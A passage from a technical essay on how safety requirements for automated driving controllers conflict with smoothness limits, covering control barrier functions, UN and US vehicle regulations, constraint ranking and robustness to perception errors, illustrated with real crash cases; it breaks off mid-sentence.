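A car on a road normally approaches an obstacle from one side, so this theorem does not cover it. For the car, the paper's theorems imply only that a continuous controller must give up the best route from some starting points. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that obstacles of this kind require a discontinuous controller.

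A controller whose output jumps can still give a smooth ride. Zou and colleagues' network proposes several actions, gives each a weight, and takes the one with the highest weight. They apply spectral normalisation so that the network doesn't approximate the jump with a very steep slope. The choice between left and right is abrupt, but the car can then move over gently. Moving 2.2 m sideways in the 3.3 seconds before it reaches the truck requires a peak lateral acceleration of about 1.2 m/s² and a jerk of about 2.3 m/s³, both well within the UN caps. The safe controller therefore breaks every Lipschitz limit, but the motion it produces can meet a fairly strict jerk limit. The controller does have to keep to its choice, because if it chose again at every step, measurement noise near the middle could make it alternate between left and right until it was too late to go either way.

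### Safe actions that do not fit together

A control barrier function requires at least one suitable action in every state. In *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, de Sa and Ames (2026) prove that these actions cannot always be combined into a continuous controller.

One of their examples is a point that must stay inside a disc of radius 1. It moves according to dx/dt = x + u, so it drifts outward faster the further it is from the centre. The action u is a push in any direction, always with strength 1. In every state, a push straight toward the centre satisfies the barrier condition for h = 1 − ‖x‖², so h is a valid barrier function.

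On the edge of the disc, the drift also has strength 1, so the only safe push is straight toward the centre. The direction of the push therefore makes one full turn over one trip around the edge. If the controller is continuous, the direction must also make one full turn on every smaller circle, because the number of full turns is a whole number and cannot change gradually. But on a tiny circle around the centre, a continuous controller pushes in almost the same direction everywhere, so the direction makes no full turn. No continuous controller can therefore keep the point in the disc from every starting state.

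The obstruction in this example arises because the thruster is all-or-nothing. If the machine could also push more gently, the continuous rule u = −x would hold the point still wherever it was.

The general result rests on a theorem about closed and bounded safe sets with a non-zero *Euler characteristic*, which for a region in the plane is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. If the motion under a controller varies continuously with the state and never points out of such a set at its edge, the motion must be zero somewhere in the set. De Sa and Ames apply this to the difference between the machine's motion and a comparison motion that points outward or along the edge. That difference must also be zero somewhere, so the machine must be able to match the comparison motion in at least one state. In the disc, the comparison motion is x, and matching it would take a push of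 zero.

The theorem covers a disc, which has an Euler characteristic of 1. It does not apply to a ring, which has one piece and one hole and therefore an Euler characteristic of zero. This makes sense because a machine that cannot stop can circle the hole forever. A fenced yard with one pillar is also a ring, but a yard with two pillars has an Euler characteristic of −1, so the theorem covers it. The theorem does not cover the lane with the truck, because a road that goes on indefinitely is not a bounded set.

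De Sa and Ames also consider machines that cannot move directly in every direction, such as a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes. Simple car models are in the same class because a car cannot slide sideways. For a covered safe set, such a machine has no continuous controller that satisfies the barrier condition both inside the set and slightly outside it. A parked car can stay safe by not moving, but no continuous controller would also bring it back from every small excursion outside the set.

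The same paper proves that a smooth controller exists if some action satisfies the barrier condition with room to spare in every state of the safe set, provided that the system varies continuously, the action enters it linearly, and the action's size is unlimited. These results therefore do not show that safety usually requires discontinuity. It may be required when the available actions are restricted or only just sufficient. If no continuous controller is safe, raising the Lipschitz constant L does not help, because a Lipschitz controller is continuous for any L.

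### The steering cap in UN rules

Regulators have argued about a similar conflict in rules for real roads. UN Regulation 79 caps lateral acceleration at 3 m/s², and a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) debated exceptions to the cap between 2019 and 2021.

According to UNECE's *UN R79* (2019), the electric-vehicle association AVERE proposed raising the cap to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing temperatures. AVERE had presented videos, simulations and fleet data, and Tesla had given the working party a driving demonstration. The European Commission, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the car makers' association OICA supported the change. Experts from Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns. The Dutch expert argued that the handling problems a manufacturer had reported came from its own design choices, not the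 regulation.

AVERE then proposed a narrower exception that would let a car exceed 3 m/s² by up to 40%, for at most two seconds, if a bend tightened unexpectedly. According to UNECE's *UN R79*, the aim was to avoid behaviour that might surprise or confuse the driver and those in the vehicles behind. The working party could not reach consensus on this proposal either. UNECE's *UN R79* (2020) reports that when AVERE submitted it again, France, the European Commission and the United Kingdom supported it. The Dutch expert objected that it could lead to overreliance and to mode confusion, in which drivers lose track of what the system is doing. AVERE withdrew the proposal in autumn 2021.

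The running example suggests that both sides were partly right. At 30 m/s, a car limited to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration can follow a bend with a radius of 300 m. If the bend tightens to 250 m, the car needs 3.6 m/s² and starts to drift outward. At constant speed, it would cross the marking after about 1.7 seconds. But if it brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as the bend tightens, it drifts only 0.68 m and stays in its lane without exceeding the cap. This fits the Dutch view that the manufacturer could have designed the system differently.

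If the bend tightens to a radius of 214 m, the car needs 4.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the most that AVERE's exception would have allowed. To stay in its lane under the existing cap on abrupt steering, it would have to brake at about 5 m/s², the kind of abrupt braking that AVERE expected to confuse the drivers behind.

### The case for caps

Engineers have good reasons to limit abrupt braking, even though the Tempe crash makes such limits look indefensible. The first is that false alarms can cause needless emergency stops. ATG's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times before the crash, or roughly 560,000 miles. One needless emergency stop per 1,000 miles would have meant about 560 of them on this route alone. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the crash, says that a developer can make the ride smoother simply by having the car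 brake for fewer things. It recommends braking more readily when the software cannot tell a pedestrian from a swirl of leaves, until the developer has a way to distinguish them.

Hard braking also endangers the people behind. Of 37 crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in autonomous mode before Tempe, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The count does not show how many of the test cars had braked hard, so it is weak evidence about jerk limits, but the mechanism is real. Suppose the car behind is also travelling at 19.3 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 7 m/s² immediately, the driver behind needs a gap of 29 m. If the car in front builds up to 7 m/s² with jerk capped at 5 m/s³, a gap of 16 m is enough. The cap reduces the gap needed behind by 13 m, but it also adds 13 m to the front car's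 stopping distance, which endangers a pedestrian ahead. The driver behind is protected by a seat belt and a crumple zone and the pedestrian is not, which matters when deciding which limit should yield.

A third argument is that gentle automation is easier for a person to override. This was part of ATG's reasoning, since it treated the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The Dutch concern about overreliance is related, because drivers may come to believe that a steering system needs no supervision if it handles tight bends on its own. But the argument depends on somebody watching the road, and the board concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. ATG had made monitoring harder about five months before the crash by reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one.

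## Outcome requirements and which constraint yields

ATG's software kept to its jerk limit in the Tempe crash even though harder braking would have softened the impact. A specification can prevent this by stating which outcomes the car must avoid and which limits it may exceed when it cannot meet every requirement.

### What engineers can check, and when

An *outcome requirement* is a requirement on what happens, such as no contact with a pedestrian or no more than 140 N on a trapped hand. It leaves open how the machine moves. It is harder to check in advance than a smoothness limit or a state constraint.

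| Requirement | Before the car drives | While it drives | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness limit, such as a jerk cap | Engineers can often prove it from the controller and the car alone | The car can measure its own motion | A log of the car's motion is enough |
| State constraint, such as staying in the lane | A proof also needs a model of the road | The car also has to detect the lane | The log has to be compared with the real markings |
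| Outcome requirement, such as no injury | Tests and simulations give evidence for the cases they cover | The car can only predict the outcome | The outcome is known |

"No contact" can also be written as a state constraint, a gap greater than zero. Injury is harder to express this way because it depends on facts the state may leave out, such as whether there is a table behind the hand. A controller therefore needs a proxy it can calculate quickly enough to act on, such as the time to collision. Engineers can still use the outcome requirement to judge whether the proxy was a good one.

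### A driver-assistance rule, clause by clause

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, contains all three kinds of requirement. It covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake while a driver supervises, including some that go beyond what the older steering rule, UN Regulation 79, allows.

| Clause | What it excludes | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
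| Lateral acceleration of at most 3 m/s² for cars | Flipping the wheels, which produces 5.6 m/s² | The half-degree drift |
| Lateral jerk of at most 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second | Flipping the wheels, which averages about 22 m/s³ | The half-degree drift |
| No unintentional crossing of a lane marking | The half-degree drift, and driving straight on in a bend | Rolling into a pedestrian in the lane |
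| An aim to avoid or soften a collision once the system detects the risk | Rolling on toward a pedestrian it has detected | Hitting someone it has not detected |

The jerk clause also has a gap. The average jerk over half a second is the change in acceleration over that time divided by 0.5, so it is zero if the acceleration repeats every half second. For example, a car could sway twice a second, with its lateral acceleration swinging between 2.9 m/s² left and 2.9 m/s² right. It would move less than 2 cm to either side and its jerk would peak at about 36 m/s³, yet it would meet both numerical caps. Only the more general duty to help keep the car in a "stable position" would count against it.

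The lane clause is also weaker than it looks, because the manufacturer has to guarantee lane keeping only up to a lateral acceleration that it declares itself, which can be at most 3 m/s². A manufacturer that declared 2 m/s² would guarantee lane keeping at 30 m/s only in bends with a radius of at least 450 m. However, the system must also be able to slow down for bends, and at 22 m/s the same car could follow a bend with a radius of 250 m.

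Regulation 171 sets no general numerical cap on braking. During a lane change, it limits deceleration to 2 m/s², except to avoid or soften an imminent collision. Otherwise, deceleration must remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, unless safety requires stronger braking. The car must also have a separate emergency braking system, and the assistance system may not suppress emergency braking once it activates. ATG's design would not have met this requirement, because its software switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the software was driving.

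The regulation uses "shall" for what a system is expected to do always and "shall aim to" for what may not always be possible. It applies "shall" to the jerk cap and "shall aim to" to collision avoidance. The distinction makes sense as a description of what a manufacturer can promise, since a car can always limit its own steering but cannot always avoid someone who steps out in front of it. If it were read as a ranking, however, comfort would take priority over a pedestrian's life.

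The clause allows lateral acceleration above 3 m/s² if the system shows the driver what is happening, the driver is not under a warning for inattention, and the car stays controllable and keeps to the detected speed limit. It gives avoiding disturbance to traffic as an example of a reason to exceed the cap. The clause sets no higher limit, so it is looser than the exception that AVERE failed to get into Regulation 79.

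Driver monitoring cannot replace the lane clause. Regulation 171 requires a warning after the driver has looked away for five seconds, which is too late to catch the half-degree drift.

Some checks are possible only after harm has happened. Manufacturers must notify the approval authority of any collision they learn of in which someone needed medical assistance or an airbag deployed, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. They must then investigate whether the system contributed.

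### When the car does the driving

*Automated lane keeping systems* drive without supervision on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and separated from oncoming traffic by a barrier or other means. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs these systems, ranks the duties almost the other way round. The system "shall not" cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, while it "shall aim" for stable motion within the lane.

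It must also keep the car from unintentionally crossing a lane marking, but this requirement can yield when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. The system may then brake as hard as the car can and may steer across the marking. Crossing must be at least as safe as braking and must not cause another collision or force another driver to brake unmanageably. The system should also aim to avoid needing an emergency maneuver if it could have detected the danger earlier.

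For some situations, the regulation specifies when a collision counts as avoidable. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is more than

v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The other vehicle must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Multiplying the formula by v_rel gives the distance needed to lose the extra speed at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. So this is a reachability condition, which demands a good outcome only from states in which a certain standard of braking can still produce one.

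Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and a truck cuts in at 20 m/s. Under the outcome requirement, the car must avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 11.8 m. With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, it would need 13.3 m even with unlimited braking and an instant reaction. The requirement therefore rules out such a cap in emergencies, although it does not include a limit on jerk.

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2026 proposal to clarify the wording of the regulation's collision duty. That September, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed aligning part of the regulation's safety-management rules with Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs).

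### The American no-contact tests

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US rule published in the eCFR, tests the outcome directly. A car passes a test run only if it does not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead. Without help from the driver, it must stop for a stationary vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h. If the driver also brakes, the range is 70 to 100 km/h.

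These tests also restrict jerk caps indirectly. In one, both vehicles travel at 80 km/h with as little as 12 m between them, and the front one may brake at 0.5 g. The car behind then has about 62 m to stop. If it can brake at 9 m/s² but its jerk is capped at 2 m/s³, it needs about 70 m and fails. With a cap of 5 m/s³, it needs about 46 m, so it could pass if the system reacted quickly enough.

The same rule limits unnecessary braking. In tests for false alarms, one of which uses a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, the system must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. This is a good way to combine the two concerns that conflicted at Tempe, because the car has to brake hard when there is something to hit and the limit applies only when there is not. However, a track test covers few of the false alarms that a car meets in traffic.

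The rule's timing is uncertain. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the main car makers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a road-safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

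### Hard safety and soft smoothness

Inside a controller, the simplest way to rank two constraints is to make one hard and the other soft. A *hard* constraint must hold. The controller may break a *soft* constraint at a cost. The quadratic program of a safety filter can include both:

minimise (u − u₀)² + pσ²,
subject to the safety condition and |u − u_prev| ≤ δ + σ, with σ ≥ 0.

Here u₀ is the proposed action, u_prev is the previous action, and δ is the comfortable change per step. The *slack* σ measures how far the change from u_prev to u₀ exceeds δ, and p sets the penalty for that excess.

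Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, is not yet braking, and is 75 m from a stopped truck. To stop in time, it must brake at 30²/(2 × 75) = 6 m/s² from now on. A jerk cap of 5 m/s³ lets its acceleration change by only 0.5 m/s² in a 0.1-second step.

- If both constraints are hard, the program has no solution.
- If only safety is hard, the program chooses 6 m/s² with a slack of 5.5, and the car stops just in time.
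- If only the jerk cap is hard and the brakes can reach 7 m/s², the car hits the truck at about 11.7 m/s.
- If both are soft, with equal quadratic penalties for falling short of 6 and for exceeding 0.5, the program chooses 3.25 m/s². Making the safety penalty ten times as heavy raises this to 5.5 m/s², which is still too little.

With a quadratic penalty, no finite weight gives exactly 6 m/s², because the penalty for a tiny shortfall is almost zero. A penalty proportional to the shortfall can give exactly 6 m/s² if its weight is large enough, but the engineer has to know how large that is.

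### Strict priorities

A hard safety constraint gives no guidance when the car cannot satisfy it. If the truck is only 50 m away, braking at 7 m/s² cannot prevent a collision, but it can make it less severe. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) proposes a ranking of rules that handles such cases.

Each rule in a *rulebook* assigns a trajectory a number that measures how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook also gives some rules priority over others. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, B breaks a higher-priority rule more badly than A.

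Take three plans for the car 50 m from the truck, with the lane to the left free:

| Plan | Speed at impact | Distance over the marking | Peak jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake with jerk capped at 5 m/s³ | 22.0 m/s | 0 m | 5 m/s³ |
| Brake at 7 m/s² at once | 14.1 m/s | 0 m | about 70 m/s³ |
| Swerve into the free lane | No impact | 1.85 m | about 80 m/s³ |

If avoiding impact ranks above keeping the lane, and keeping the lane ranks above limiting jerk, the swerve is best. It breaks both lower rules more badly than the other plans, but it does better on the top rule, which takes priority. If another car occupies the left lane and the swerve would hit it at more than 14.1 m/s, hard braking becomes the best plan. At Tempe, ATG's software instead ranked limiting jerk above avoiding impact.

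A weighted sum can produce a different answer. Suppose a plan gets 1 penalty point per m/s of impact speed, 10 per metre over the marking and 0.1 per m/s³ of jerk above the cap. Gentle braking then gets 22.0 points, hard braking 20.6 and the swerve 26.0, so the car brakes hard and hits the truck even though the next lane is free. Halving the penalty for crossing the marking makes the swerve best. The original weights don't look reckless, and an engineer might find the problem only by testing this particular situation.

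Censi and colleagues allow a rulebook to leave some pairs of rules unranked, which is useful when people disagree or the law doesn't specify a priority. But some trajectories then can't be ranked against each other, so the controller needs another way to choose between them.

Strict priority also lets the smallest improvement on the top rule outweigh any loss on the rules below it, so a car might swerve across two lanes to reduce its impact speed by 0.01 m/s. Engineers can avoid this by rounding the top rule's measure so that negligible differences count as equal.

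### Intervening smoothly

Letting smoothness yield does not mean that every safety intervention has to be abrupt. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe AutoSafe, which blends a learned controller's action with that of a safe fallback controller:

u = (1 − λ)u_learned + λu_safe.

The weight λ depends on a margin m, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge:

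λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The learned parameter p determines how late the fallback takes over. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 and 0.08 for p = 5. At the edge, λ is 1 for every p, so the fallback has full control. Smoothness therefore affects only how the system approaches the edge, and the guarantee comes from the fallback.

The table compares AutoSafe with a control barrier filter and with a method that switches abruptly to the same kind of fallback. It gives averages over five training runs.

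| Task | AutoSafe: return / violations | Abrupt switch: return / violations | Barrier filter: return / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 477.7 / 0 | 384.5 / 0 | 448.2 / 43.8 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −131.2 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | −143.4 / 13.4 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 740.8 / 0 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 132.4 / 876.6 |
| Walking a four-legged robot | 2,015.2 / 0 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 12.9 / 17,502.0 |

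AutoSafe's clearest advantage is on the quadrotor. On the walking robot, the difference in return between AutoSafe and the abrupt switch is small compared with the scatter between runs. The barrier filter's violations mean that at least one assumption of its invariance proof failed in these tests. The main gain the paper reports is in learning. When a filter replaces the learned action entirely, the controller gets little information about how to improve, but blending preserves some of that information. The tests measured return and violations, not jerk, so they do not establish how smooth the motion would be.

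Blending also brings back the problem of passing left or right. If the learned controller steers left around the truck and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture goes straight ahead. Mixing two permitted actions gives another permitted action here, but not necessarily a safe one. AutoSafe protects against this by having the fallback take over completely while it can still keep the system safe. The main tests do not cover this case, because their safe region is an ellipsoid with no obstacle in the middle.

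### Limits on accumulated deviation

A slow drift can also indefinitely satisfy a limit on how far the car may move sideways in each step. The half-degree drift moves the car 2.6 cm sideways per 0.1-second step, so it never violates a limit of 3 cm per step, even though the car crosses the marking after 33 steps.

Adding up the steps does catch it:

|Σ (y(i+1) − y(i))| = |y(k) − y(0)| ≤ D.

With D = 0.5 m, a car that started in the middle breaks this limit after 1.9 seconds, with 0.35 m of margin left. Movements to the left and right have opposite signs and cancel in this sum, so the car that flips its wheels passes. If the engineer adds up the sizes of the movements instead, that car's total reaches 0.85 m in about six seconds, even though the car never leaves the middle of the lane.

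The American braking tests limit both change and accumulated deviation. To make test runs comparable, Standard No. 127 requires the car in the stationary-vehicle test to turn at no more than 1 degree per second and stay within 0.3 m of its intended path until the warning. The turning limit alone would let a car at 80 km/h turn half a degree in half a second, hold that heading, and end a five-second approach about 0.9 m off its path. The car would exceed the deviation limit after about 1.8 seconds.

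The starting point of the sum has to stay fixed. If the sum restarts every two seconds with an allowance of 0.3 m, the car can keep drifting at 0.15 m/s and cross the marking in less than six seconds. The sum also has to follow the lane. In a bend, a car that keeps to its original straight line doesn't deviate from that line, but it leaves the road. Measuring deviation from the middle of the lane turns the limit into a state constraint.

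Accumulated limits are most useful when a machine can measure its own motion but not the hazard. The US standard for electronic stability control (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) calculates a car's sideways displacement by integrating its lateral acceleration twice from the start of steering. This works for a short test, but errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a displacement error of 0.84 m after 5.8 seconds.

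### Requiring progress

A stationary car has no jerk, stays in its lane and satisfies the barrier condition for every fixed object around it, but it can still cause a serious crash. If it has stopped in a motorway lane just beyond a rise, an approaching driver may not see it until 80 m away. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 m to stop, so would hit the stationary car at about 20 m/s.

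A *progress requirement* excludes this by stating that the machine must get somewhere. Violations of "the car must eventually reach its exit" can't be detected during a drive, because no finite recording proves that the car never will. A deadline makes violations detectable, for example by requiring the car to clear a junction within 20 seconds of the way becoming free. Without the condition that the way is free, the car would have to drive into traffic to meet the deadline.

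The UN rules contain mild outcome requirements. Regulation 171 requires the system to aim to avoid disrupting traffic and to complete maneuvers without undue delay. Under Regulation 157, if the driver does not take over when asked, the car must stop in the place that minimises risk, with its hazard lights on. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, because stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than reaching the hard shoulder.

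Progress usually has to rank below avoiding collisions, but a strict ranking again leaves the car stationary. Every journey carries some risk of a collision. If the top rule minimises that risk with no tolerance, and counts only collisions the car would cause by moving, the best plan is never to set off. Engineers therefore need to set an acceptable level of risk before progress can affect the choice of plan.

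Safety specifications also need to define when the duty to move no longer applies. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman because its software was designed to move it out of traffic after a collision, which is reasonable unless someone is under the car. Regulation 157 requires the system to respond, for example by stopping the car, to any collision that a careful driver would notice and that national law requires drivers to respond to.

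## Wrong measurements, wrong models and missing hazards

Even a well-ranked set of requirements depends on the car's estimate of its position and surroundings. A controller can apply a barrier condition only to that estimate, so the condition protects the estimated state, which may differ from the real one.

In the Mountain View crash, the Tesla was tracking the edges of the gore as if they were lane lines. A barrier condition on the distance to those edges would have required no correction, because the margin for a car in the middle would have kept growing until the impact. The gore widened to 5.3 m, which would have left up to 1.7 m on each side, twice as much as in the 3.6 m lane.

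A car could hand control back to its driver if it reliably detected that its perception was poor. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined how often production cars report poor perception when it occurs. They analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models and compared the lane-detection status shown to the driver with the driver's steering and the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road. The seconds in which the markings were hard to see were not labelled, so they used a statistical model to infer them from how often the three signals agreed. By this estimate, the status read "not detected" in only 47% of those seconds, while the separate system had low confidence in 80%. The model assumes that the signals err independently, so glare that affects both cameras would bias the estimate.

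### A lane edge 0.3 m out of place

Suppose the car's software places the left marking 0.3 m too far left. The estimated margin is then ĥ = h + 0.3, and the controller applies the barrier condition to ĥ, with γ = 0.5 per second.

The condition lets the half-degree drift continue at 0.26 m/s until ĥ falls to 0.52 m. The true margin is then only 0.22 m, and 2.4 seconds have passed instead of 1.2. If the controller slows the drift only as much as the condition requires, the true margin follows

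h(t) = 0.52 e^(−0.5(t − 2.4)) − 0.3.

The car crosses the marking after 3.5 seconds, about a quarter of a second later than it would with no barrier condition, and ends up almost 0.3 m over it. The estimated margin stays positive throughout, so the controller would log no violation.

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.3 m, they can subtract 0.3 m from the estimated margin. The car then stays in its lane, but it can use only 0.55 m instead of 0.85 m on each side of the lane's center.

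The usable space shrinks much further if the heading is also uncertain. An error of half a degree means that the car may be drifting 0.26 m/s faster in either direction than its software estimates. Let ŷ be the estimated offset and v̂ the estimated sideways speed, both positive to the left. To satisfy the barrier condition for both markings in the worst case, the car needs

v̂ + 0.26 ≤ 0.5(0.55 − ŷ) and −v̂ + 0.26 ≤ 0.5(0.55 + ŷ).

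In the middle of the lane, this allows an estimated sideways speed of only about 1 cm/s. Anywhere else, the car has to head back toward the middle. If the heading error can exceed about 0.53 degrees, no sideways speed satisfies both conditions. Raising γ to 2 per second solves this, but the car then corrects later and more abruptly.

Subtracting a buffer would not have helped at Mountain View, because a buffer large enough to cover that error would have left no usable lane. The car would have needed an independent source, such as a map, to check its camera against. The Royal Majesty had such a source in Loran-C.

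### Input-to-state safety

The controller's model of the car can also be wrong, for example because of a crosswind or a steering fault. Engineers often represent such errors as a disturbance d added to the action, so that dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + d).

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, recall a lane-keeping application in which small sensing errors took vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes. The usual remedy was a buffer, but engineers had no general way to calculate how large it should be. *Input-to-state safety* provides one. A safe set has this property if the system always stays within a slightly larger set,

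h(x) ≥ −η(d̄),

where d̄ is the size of the largest disturbance and η is an increasing function with η(0) = 0.

To achieve this, the controller has to satisfy a stricter barrier condition. With b = ∇h · g(x) for the effect of the action on the margin, the condition is

∇h · f(x) + bu ≥ −γh + ε‖b‖².

A disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most ‖b‖d̄, so

dh/dt ≥ −γh + ε‖b‖² − ‖b‖d̄ ≥ −γh − d̄²/(4ε).

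The last step holds because ε‖b‖² − ‖b‖d̄ is smallest when ‖b‖ = d̄/(2ε). A system that starts in the safe set therefore never goes further past the set's edge than h = −d̄²/(4εγ). Doubling the disturbance makes this bound four times as large, and doubling ε halves it.

In one of the paper's examples, dx/dt = −x + x²u and x must not exceed 2. With u = 0 and no disturbance, x shrinks toward zero. But if x starts at 2, a constant disturbance of 1 makes it grow without limit. With u = −x², the theorem guarantees that x stays below 2.25. The bound is cautious, because at x = 2 the system then moves inward even with the disturbance.

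Suppose the car's controller sets the sideways velocity directly and a fault adds up to 0.26 m/s to it. Under the ordinary barrier condition with γ = 0.5, the car could go as far as 0.52 m over the marking. With ε = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.34 m. With ε = 0.5, it would fall to 0.07 m, but the lane is too narrow for that value because a car in the middle would have to move away from both markings at once.

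The stricter condition also assumes that the car can produce the extra action. Suppose the controller is designed for a braking deceleration of 7 m/s², and it starts full braking when the car is travelling at 30 m/s and is 64 m from a stopped truck. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², the car hits the truck at about 16 m/s, and no command can make it brake harder. A controller designed for 5 m/s² would avoid the collision, but it would have to start braking 90 m from the truck.

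### Barrier conditions for an uncertain state

Let δ be the largest possible distance between the estimated state x̂ and the true state x. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, require

∇h · f(x̂) + ∇h · g(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ δ(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖),

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of ∇h · f, α(h) and ∇h · g. The right side is the most that the left side can change between the estimated state and the true one, so the ordinary barrier condition holds at the true state. Larger actions need more room because their effect is also uncertain. Engineers have to know δ in advance, and for some systems no action satisfies the condition.

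Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a condition that does not contain δ:

∇h · f(x) + bu + α(h(x)) ≥ c₁‖b‖ + c₂‖b‖².

The controller evaluates it at the estimated state. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is L, a wrong estimate changes the action by at most Lδ. As long as Lδ ≤ c₁, the system stays in the original safe set. For larger errors, it stays in an enlarged set where

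α(h(x)) ≥ −(Lδ − c₁)²/(4c₂).

A smoothness limit contributes directly to safety here, because halving L doubles the error the controller can tolerate. But the controller also has to satisfy the barrier condition, so L = 0 does not by itself make a constant controller safe. Raising c₁ without limit does not work either, because it makes the controller more sensitive and so raises L.

For the misplaced marking, the sideways speed allowed by the barrier condition changes by 0.5 m/s per metre of margin, so L = 0.5 and an error of 0.3 m changes the allowed speed by at most 0.15 m/s. If we set c₁ = 0.15 and ignore the small c₂ term, the speed toward the marking may be at most 0.5ĥ − 0.15 = 0.5(ĥ − 0.3), which is the same as moving the edge inward by 0.3 m.

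If actions are unlimited, engineers can tighten any control barrier function in this way. The paper's simulation of a robot in a corridor shows the drawback. The robot's commanded path went outside the corridor, and measurement errors made the robot appear further from the edge than it was. With the ordinary barrier condition, the robot left the corridor even at an error level of 0.1. With c₁ = c₂ = 2 and the same error level, it stayed close to the middle instead of following the path.

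Two papers from 2026 reduce this caution and examine its limits. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) requires the ordinary barrier condition to hold for every state consistent with the measurement, without using worst-case Lipschitz constants. In a one-variable example, the estimate is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. No action satisfies Dean and colleagues' condition there, but the action u = 2 is safe for every state in that range.

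When measurements are uncertain, sometimes no action is safe for every state the system could be in. Suppose a truck has stopped in the middle of the car's lane, and the car must pass on one side. If the software places the car 0.1 m left of the middle with an error of up to 0.3 m, the car could be on either side. Steering left increases the sideways clearance if the car is on the left but reduces it if the car is on the right. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) simulates a controller that always chooses a safe action when one exists, but still reaches states where none exists. The paper adds further barriers to keep the system in states where it is known whether an action increases or reduces the safety margin. This protects only part of the original safe set, and the proof assumes no limits on the actions.

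All these guarantees need a bound on the error, which can be hard to get for a camera. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) points out that the errors of learned perception can be heavily biased and vary with the state, unlike the sensor noise in control textbooks. A bound measured on fresh lane markings may therefore be wrong for faded ones.

### Hazards that nobody listed

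Engineers usually give each hazard its own margin, h₁ to hₙ, and require a barrier condition for each. Suppose the car has margins for both lane markings and for vehicles ahead, but none for a ladder lying in the middle of the lane. The car is centred and no vehicle is near, so the safety filter passes the driving command unchanged and the car hits the ladder at 30 m/s.

The invariance proof is still correct, because the safe set contains every state that meets the listed conditions, including states where the car is hitting the ladder. Moving the ladder doesn't change any of the margins, just as moving the lane marking doesn't change any jerk limit.

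Real systems have had such gaps for ordinary hazards. Tesla's collision warning did not account for crash attenuators, ATG's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Cruise's did not account for people under the car.

An engineer can cover more hazards by specifying where the car may go instead of what it must avoid. For example, h could be the length of road the sensors have confirmed to be empty, minus the car's stopping distance. At 30 m/s, with braking at 7 m/s², the car would need at least 64 m of confirmed empty road. The ladder would then count as a hazard even if the software could not identify it.

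However, the car would also brake for steam or a plastic bag if its sensors could not rule out a solid object, causing the false alarms that worried ATG. Hazards that do not occupy the road ahead, such as ice or a person already under the car, would still need their own requirements.

### Searching for smooth failures

Before deployment, engineers can search in simulation for cases in which a car moves smoothly into harm. Let w describe a scenario, including the road, the other traffic, the wind and the measurement errors. The task is to

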